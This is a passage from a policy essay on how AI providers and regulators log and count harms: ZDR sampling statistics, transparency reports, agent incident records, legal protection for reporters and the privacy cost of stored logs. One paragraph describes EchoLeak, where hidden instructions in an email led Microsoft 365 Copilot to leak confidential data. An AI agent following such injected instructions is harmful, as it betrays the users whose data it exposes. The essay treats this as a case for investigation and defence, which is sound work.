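These fields suit a system that fails visibly. A chatbot that helps a fraudster produces no error code, so the log would show harm only if automated monitoring detected it. The draft also makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. This is a sensible way to save storage, but it makes unexpected harms the most likely to go unrecorded, so an analyst would have to treat them as missing not at random.

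The draft does address failures in logging itself. It includes a clause on detecting anomalies in the logging component, which might have caught the fault that lost OpenAI months of audit logs. Developers must also document what the system does when it runs out of memory for logs. An inspector could learn from this documentation how the log is supposed to fail, but not how many entries it has lost.

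For systems that could cause irreversible harm, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* goes further than the AI Act's six-month requirement by making providers keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This rightly ties retention to how long harm takes to discover, but the provider has to estimate that delay, and the estimate will be too short if it uses only incidents whose logs survived.

The standards will be voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Act only after the Commission has reviewed that standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN plans to publish the European standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

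### Uses and figures outside the rules

Suppose 2% of the invented provider's traffic, or 200,000 conversations a month, comes from software that screens job applicants in the EU. From December 2027, the companies that sell and use new versions of that software will have to log relevant events. The AI Act does not require logs of the other 9.8 million conversations if they come from general chatbots and ordinary business tools. The Act would not stop the provider from moving more of this general traffic to ZDR.

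California's law on AI-drafted police reports is a narrow exception that already requires some AI output to be kept. A second exception, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This count is useful but easy to misread, because a chatbot that fails to recognise a suicidal user makes no referral. A falling count could mean that fewer users are in distress or that the chatbot has become worse at recognising them.

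The law requires few broader counts of exposure. Article 12 requires a log of each period of use only for remote biometric identification, and American incident reports don't have to include usage. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has published a figure for ChatGPT's search feature. But the number of users could stay the same while the number of conversations doubled. The Commission could use the AI Act to request better figures from providers of general-purpose models, but providers have no standing duty to publish them.

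None of these laws requires a company to state what share of its traffic it didn't log. Without that figure, an outsider who sees 7,000 harmful conversations can't calculate even the wide bounds that the invented provider could. A company could publish the figure without revealing anything about any user.

Private use of open-weight models is almost entirely outside the rules. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who runs a model at home has no duty to keep a log. The model's developer may have to report serious incidents under Article 55 or SB 53, but it learns of them only if somebody tells it. From December 2027, a small firm that uses a downloaded model to screen applicants may have to log events like any other company with a high-risk system, but the authorities could enforce this only if they found out that the firm was using such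 a system.

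## Which logs should be obligatory

The laws described so far leave regulators without most of the numbers they need to estimate harm. Proposals for additional logging range from a monthly count to a stored copy of every conversation, and they serve different purposes. A small sample may be enough to measure how common a harm is, but finding out why an agent emptied someone's bank account takes a full record of that case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make.

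### Six possible duties

| Duty | Unknown it removes | Cost in privacy and security | Cost in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count use by product and user group | Exposure | Low if the groups are large | Low, since billing data supply much of it |
| State the share of traffic not logged | How wide the bounds on harm are | Almost none | Almost none |
| Measure detector errors | How many flags are false and how many harms the detector misses | Reviewers read a sample of conversations | Moderate, mostly reviewers' time |
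| Record agents' actions | What an agent did and in what order | High if the record includes what the agent read | Moderate, and higher for long tasks |
| Keep the content of flagged cases | Whether a flag was right, and what went wrong | High for a small number of users | Moderate |
| Keep all content | Harms that nobody thought to look for at the time | High for everyone | High |

Usage counts matter even without counts of harm. Nicholas gives the example of Google, which stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections shortly after researchers found that leading chatbots often got them wrong. Without knowing how many people had been asking Gemini about elections, nobody could tell whether the change mainly prevented misinformation or made it harder for voters to inform themselves.

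Counts by user group are more sensitive. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests publishing what people use a system for, but giving demographic data only to auditors and government agencies. A regulator could then see whether teenagers' use had doubled without the company publishing a profile of its teenage users.

A company should break down the unlogged share of its traffic by cause, because a customer's choice of zero data retention (ZDR) and a crashed log server call for different assumptions about what is missing.

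A company would measure its detector's errors by planting test cases and having people review a sample of flags. It should also report how many incidents it learned about from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. The monitors probably caught a smaller share of all incidents than this suggests, because the total excludes undetected incidents.

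There seems to be no good reason to let companies choose whether to report usage counts, the share of use that goes unlogged, and detector errors. They may object that usage figures help competitors, but they could give the detailed figures to a regulator in confidence.

### A random sample of unlogged traffic

None of these figures would measure how much harm occurs in conversations that the provider doesn't keep, but a random sample would. The hypothetical provider could select one in 100 of its 3 million zero-data-retention (ZDR) conversations at random as they arrive, and keep those 30,000 until reviewers have read them. It would need the customers' consent in advance.

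If none of the 30,000 sampled conversations were harmful, the upper 95% confidence limit would be 3 in 30,000 by the rule of three, or about 300 harmful conversations in 3 million. Without the sample, we could not rule out that all 3 million were harmful.

If 30 of the sampled conversations were harmful, the estimate would be 3,000, because each one represents 100 conversations. The 95% interval for a count of 30 is about 20 to 43, which gives a range of roughly 2,000 to 4,300. Adding the 7,000 harmful conversations in the logs brings the total to between 9,000 and 11,300. That would settle both decisions in the earlier examples, since the provider would end ZDR only if the total reached 50,000 and adopt the safeguard only if it reached 15,000. Even a sample of 3,000 conversations would settle both if none were harmful, because the upper limit on the estimate would then be 3,000.

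Refusals weaken this method the most. Suppose customers with a fifth of the ZDR traffic refuse. The sample shrinks to 24,000 conversations, and if none of them is harmful, the customers who agreed still have at most about 300 harmful conversations. But all 600,000 of the refusing customers' unsampled conversations could be harmful, so the worst case goes back up to about 600,300. Refusals covering just 1% of the traffic would leave 30,000 conversations unsampled, a hundred times the 300 that could be missed through sampling error.

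A less extreme assumption still makes a large difference. If reviewers find 24 harmful conversations among the 24,000, the customers who agreed have about 2,400 harmful conversations across all their traffic. If the refusing customers' traffic is ten times as harmful, it adds 6,000, for a total of 8,400. An analyst who ignored the refusals and applied the same rate to all customers would report 3,000.

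The provider could make sampling a condition of zero data retention (ZDR), but some customers would leave and others would break their own confidentiality rules by agreeing. It could instead let customers who refuse read their own sample and report whether each conversation was harmful, yes or no. An easier but rougher check is to compare how often safety classifiers flag traffic from customers who refuse sampling and from those who accept it, as with logged and unlogged traffic.

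Mistakes in reading the sample matter too. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful conversations, there could still be about 600 even if they find none in the sample. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a specificity of 99.9%, the provider's detector would flag about 30 of 30,000 harmless conversations, so 30 flags could mean 3,000 harmful conversations or none. People therefore have to confirm the flags. Having them read the whole sample instead would take 1,500 hours a month at three minutes per conversation, or about nine full-time reviewers, who would also raise false alarms.

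The sample should consist of whole conversations or agent tasks, since some misuse is visible only across several requests. It would easily catch a large campaign, because a stolen key producing 43,000 conversations a month would account for about 430 of the 30,000 sampled. But a single catastrophic conversation would have only a 1% chance of being selected, so sampling can't replace detectors that run on everything.

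### Whether counts are enough without content

While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposed that AI companies publish transparency reports like those of social media platforms. For each category of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, report how often it occurred, and assess how well its filters and enforcement work. They argue that this is affordable because companies can estimate frequencies from a small sample. Software can pick out conversations about medicine or law, but an expert then has to judge whether the advice was wrong.

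Some counts depend on content. A company can count uses without reading any conversations, but it can count harms only if somebody has read some of them or has tested a detector against the judgments of people who have. A company can do this without showing the text to the public.

OpenAI's October 2025 figures show what such a report might contain and how it can fall short. Besides its estimate for suicidal planning, OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates. OpenAI also warned that later figures might not be comparable. If the 0.07% became 0.1% a year later, a reader couldn't tell whether more users were unwell or the company had widened its definition. To prevent this,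 the law could require a company that changes its method to run the old and new versions on the same month of traffic.

Some disagreement would remain no matter how carefully a company defined its terms. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Voluntary reporting has produced little so far. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that disclosure after release was among the weakest areas in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. US senators have pressed AI companies for "improved public self-reporting" in a letter published by Senator Britt's office. Nicholas sees little privacy risk in transparency reports but warns that their methods can be opaque and that companies can shape them to suit their interests. An outside auditor could partly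 remedy this by repeating the count on a small part of the same sample.

### What investigators of agent incidents need

Counts don't show why something went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. The public information doesn't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. The two failures may need different fixes, since better labelling of outside text would help mainly with the first.

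To find out, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of material:

- Activity logs of everything that went into and came out of each component, including the user's prompts, web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each.
- Documentation of the system, including its exact version and a history of changes, with access to the model itself in severe cases.
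- Details of the agent's tools, such as what they allowed it to do, how it got access and what errors occurred.

Most of this information would stay with the company. The incident report would contain a redacted log, the version numbers and a basic description of the tools, and investigators could ask for the rest. Companies would keep complete logs for a default period and extend that period if an investigation began. They could keep logs longer where an incident would be more serious, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money.

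This works only if the incident comes to light before the default period ends. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse there. Those rules would do little to prevent harm from a stolen key or an honest customer's faulty agent.

The case for compulsory logs is stronger for agents than for chat. Someone who receives a bad answer can usually save it, but a person whose agent acted while they were away may have no other account of what it did. For the same reason, a basic record of each action, its time and its result should come before any duty to keep the text the agent read. Even a complete log may leave the cause of a harm uncertain, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind its actions.

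### Who should hold the records

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) suggests the rules for US broker-dealers as a model for logs that an agent can't rewrite. Those firms must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate any altered or deleted record.

Deciding which company should keep the logs is harder than protecting them, because one task may pass through an application developer, a model provider and several outside tools. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that EU law asks each party to keep only the logs under its control, so no one is required to hold the whole trace. Storing all the logs together would solve this, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log, with its personal data and details of the agent's access rights, would be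 a high-value target for attackers. It would be better for each company to keep its own part, labelled with a shared task identifier, so that an investigator could assemble the trace of one task without all the traces being stored in one place.

*Right to History* (2026) proposes that people should own the records of agents running on their own computers and be entitled to a complete record that shows any tampering. This would help a user prove what an agent had done to their files. It would not help much in estimating misuse, because a fraudster could decline to keep the record or refuse to hand it over.

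Customer-held logs have a similar weakness when the customer is misusing the model. Leaving all logs with the provider would let it choose which of its own failures to show. Governments can compel disclosure from both, but Ezell and colleagues note that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what they receive and that no dedicated secure system exists for sharing it. For now, letting a regulator demand particular records and having an independent auditor check samples seems safer than having the government store conversations.

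### Legal protection for reports

Companies' lawyers also have reason to resist a duty to record harm. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that companies have not contributed to shared incident data in the eight years since he began work on the AI Incident Database because a plaintiff must establish harm to win damages, and an honest internal account may provide the evidence. Courts can order a company to hand it over. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

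Companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, which don't use the words "harm" and "incident". A regulator could therefore get useful numbers by requiring counts of complaints by type, without first defining "incident".

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This may well make products safer, but if it keeps the facts from plaintiffs, it probably keeps them from researchers too. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing data is less contentious, and sees H.R. 9333, a US bill introduced in June 2026, as a possible path to broader federal reporting. A security-first approach would leave out most of the harms in the earlier examples, such as bad answers to suicidal users.

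Two cases from aviation suggest that people report fewer incidents when they risk disclosure or prosecution. In 1997, Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose the contents of its incident reports under a freedom of information law. According to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007), there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In the Netherlands, prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers after a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Moxon wrote for the aviation news site FlightGlobal that controllers' reports then fell by 50%. Flying is unlikely to have become twice as safe in either country, so the probability that an incident was recorded probably fell.

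In 2001, Denmark made reporting of aviation incidents compulsory, barred authorities from disclosing the reports, and barred the state from prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. A Danish paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, described a clear improvement in reporting after two years. EU aviation rules also combine mandatory and voluntary reports with protection for the reporter, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends this combination as a model for AI.

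The comparison is imperfect because Danish law protects a pilot or controller who admits a mistake, while an AI company would be seeking protection for itself, possibly against the people it had harmed. Abraham and colleagues suggest liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses, which may have no victims. For injuries, a law could stop plaintiffs from using the company's report but still let them obtain the underlying logs. Employees who report should have the full Danish protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports the mix of compulsory and voluntary reports discussed earlier. Users have less reason than companies to withhold information.

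Confidential reports would add to public knowledge only if the regulator published totals. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to include many reports.

### Whether misuse would move elsewhere

Some people would respond to compulsory logging by switching to a model on their own computer. Suppose the invented provider has 16,000 harmful conversations a month, 9,000 of them in ZDR traffic, and a new law makes it keep all content. If the people behind 6,000 of the ZDR conversations switch, the provider's total falls to 10,000, and the law appears to have cut harm by more than a third. But if private models can do two-thirds of what these people want, 4,000 of those harmful conversations continue elsewhere, and the real reduction is 2,000, or an eighth.

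Harmless users may leave as well. The EFF argues that without privacy protection, people would hesitate to ask a chatbot about abortion pills, protests or escaping an abusive partner. If a service lost half its harmless traffic but kept its misusers, its measured harm rate would nearly double even though the number of victims had not risen.

The size of these effects is unknown, but it probably depends on which logs are required. Requiring providers to publish counts and detector errors gives a fraudster no reason to leave. If 1% of conversations are sampled, someone with one harmful conversation has a 1% chance of having it selected and might not bother to leave, while someone with 500 has a 99% chance of having at least one selected. Requiring providers to keep every conversation gives both people a reason to leave.

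Narayanan and Kapoor expect most people to prefer hosted versions of open models, because running one privately takes hardware and expertise, and they would require the hosts to report. That requirement would cover much ordinary use but miss people determined to misuse the models.

### Whether stored logs do more harm than they reveal

The EFF objects to retention because stored conversations can be used for other purposes. When it opposed the 2025 preservation order, it listed sale, theft by hackers, disclosure to police and manipulation through advertising. It has since warned that police already demand chatbot data and may seek bulk searches, as they have with search engines, where they have used warrants to request data on everyone who typed a particular phrase. Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* raises the case of a domestic abuse survivor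 whose request for a hotline later becomes evidence in court.

The EFF also rejected the suggestion behind the order that people who delete chats are probably hiding copyright infringement. Neither side had data on this. Preserving a random 1% of deleted chats would have tested it while overriding far fewer people's decisions to delete.

Stored chats have already leaked. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that a badly configured database at Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to other companies' models, exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Some users had asked how to kill themselves. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a web portal for Bondu's AI toys that let anyone with a Gmail account read children's conversations. Security researchers found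 both problems. The number of exposed chats is weak evidence of how many people were harmed. Weak security at small firms is also a poor guide to the risk at large providers, but a general logging law would apply to small firms too.

The risk depends on the amount stored, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a hypothetical provider has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and one in 1,000 exposed conversations leads to a harm such as blackmail.

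| What the provider stores at any time | Conversations | Expected cases of harm from breaches each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% sample of ZDR traffic, kept for a month | 30,000 | 0.3 |
| Today's logs, kept for a month | 7 million | 70 |
| All content, kept for a year | 120 million | 1,200 |

Keeping all logs for a year would add 1,130 cases to today's 70. If the two kinds of harm count equally and the provider handles about 120,000 harmful conversations a year, the extra logs would have to prevent about 1% of those conversations to do more good than harm, which seems achievable. If the chance of a breach were 10%, they would have to prevent more than 9%, which is much more doubtful. The sample would need to prevent only about one case every three years.

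Increasing a sample from 30,000 conversations to 300,000 would cut the sampling error to about a third, but a theft would expose ten times as many conversations. The larger sample would also cost more, though much of the cost may come from changing systems built to delete data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* (2025) reports OpenAI's complaint that the preservation order would take "months of engineering time".

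The calculation supports requiring providers to keep a sample of conversations rather than all content, at least for measuring common harms. The case for requiring them to keep flagged cases and agent records is harder to judge, because the value of those records depends on how often an investigation leads to a repair. A provider could further reduce the risk of keeping the sample by deleting each conversation once reviewers agreed on a verdict, but it could then never recheck old verdicts using a better definition of harm.
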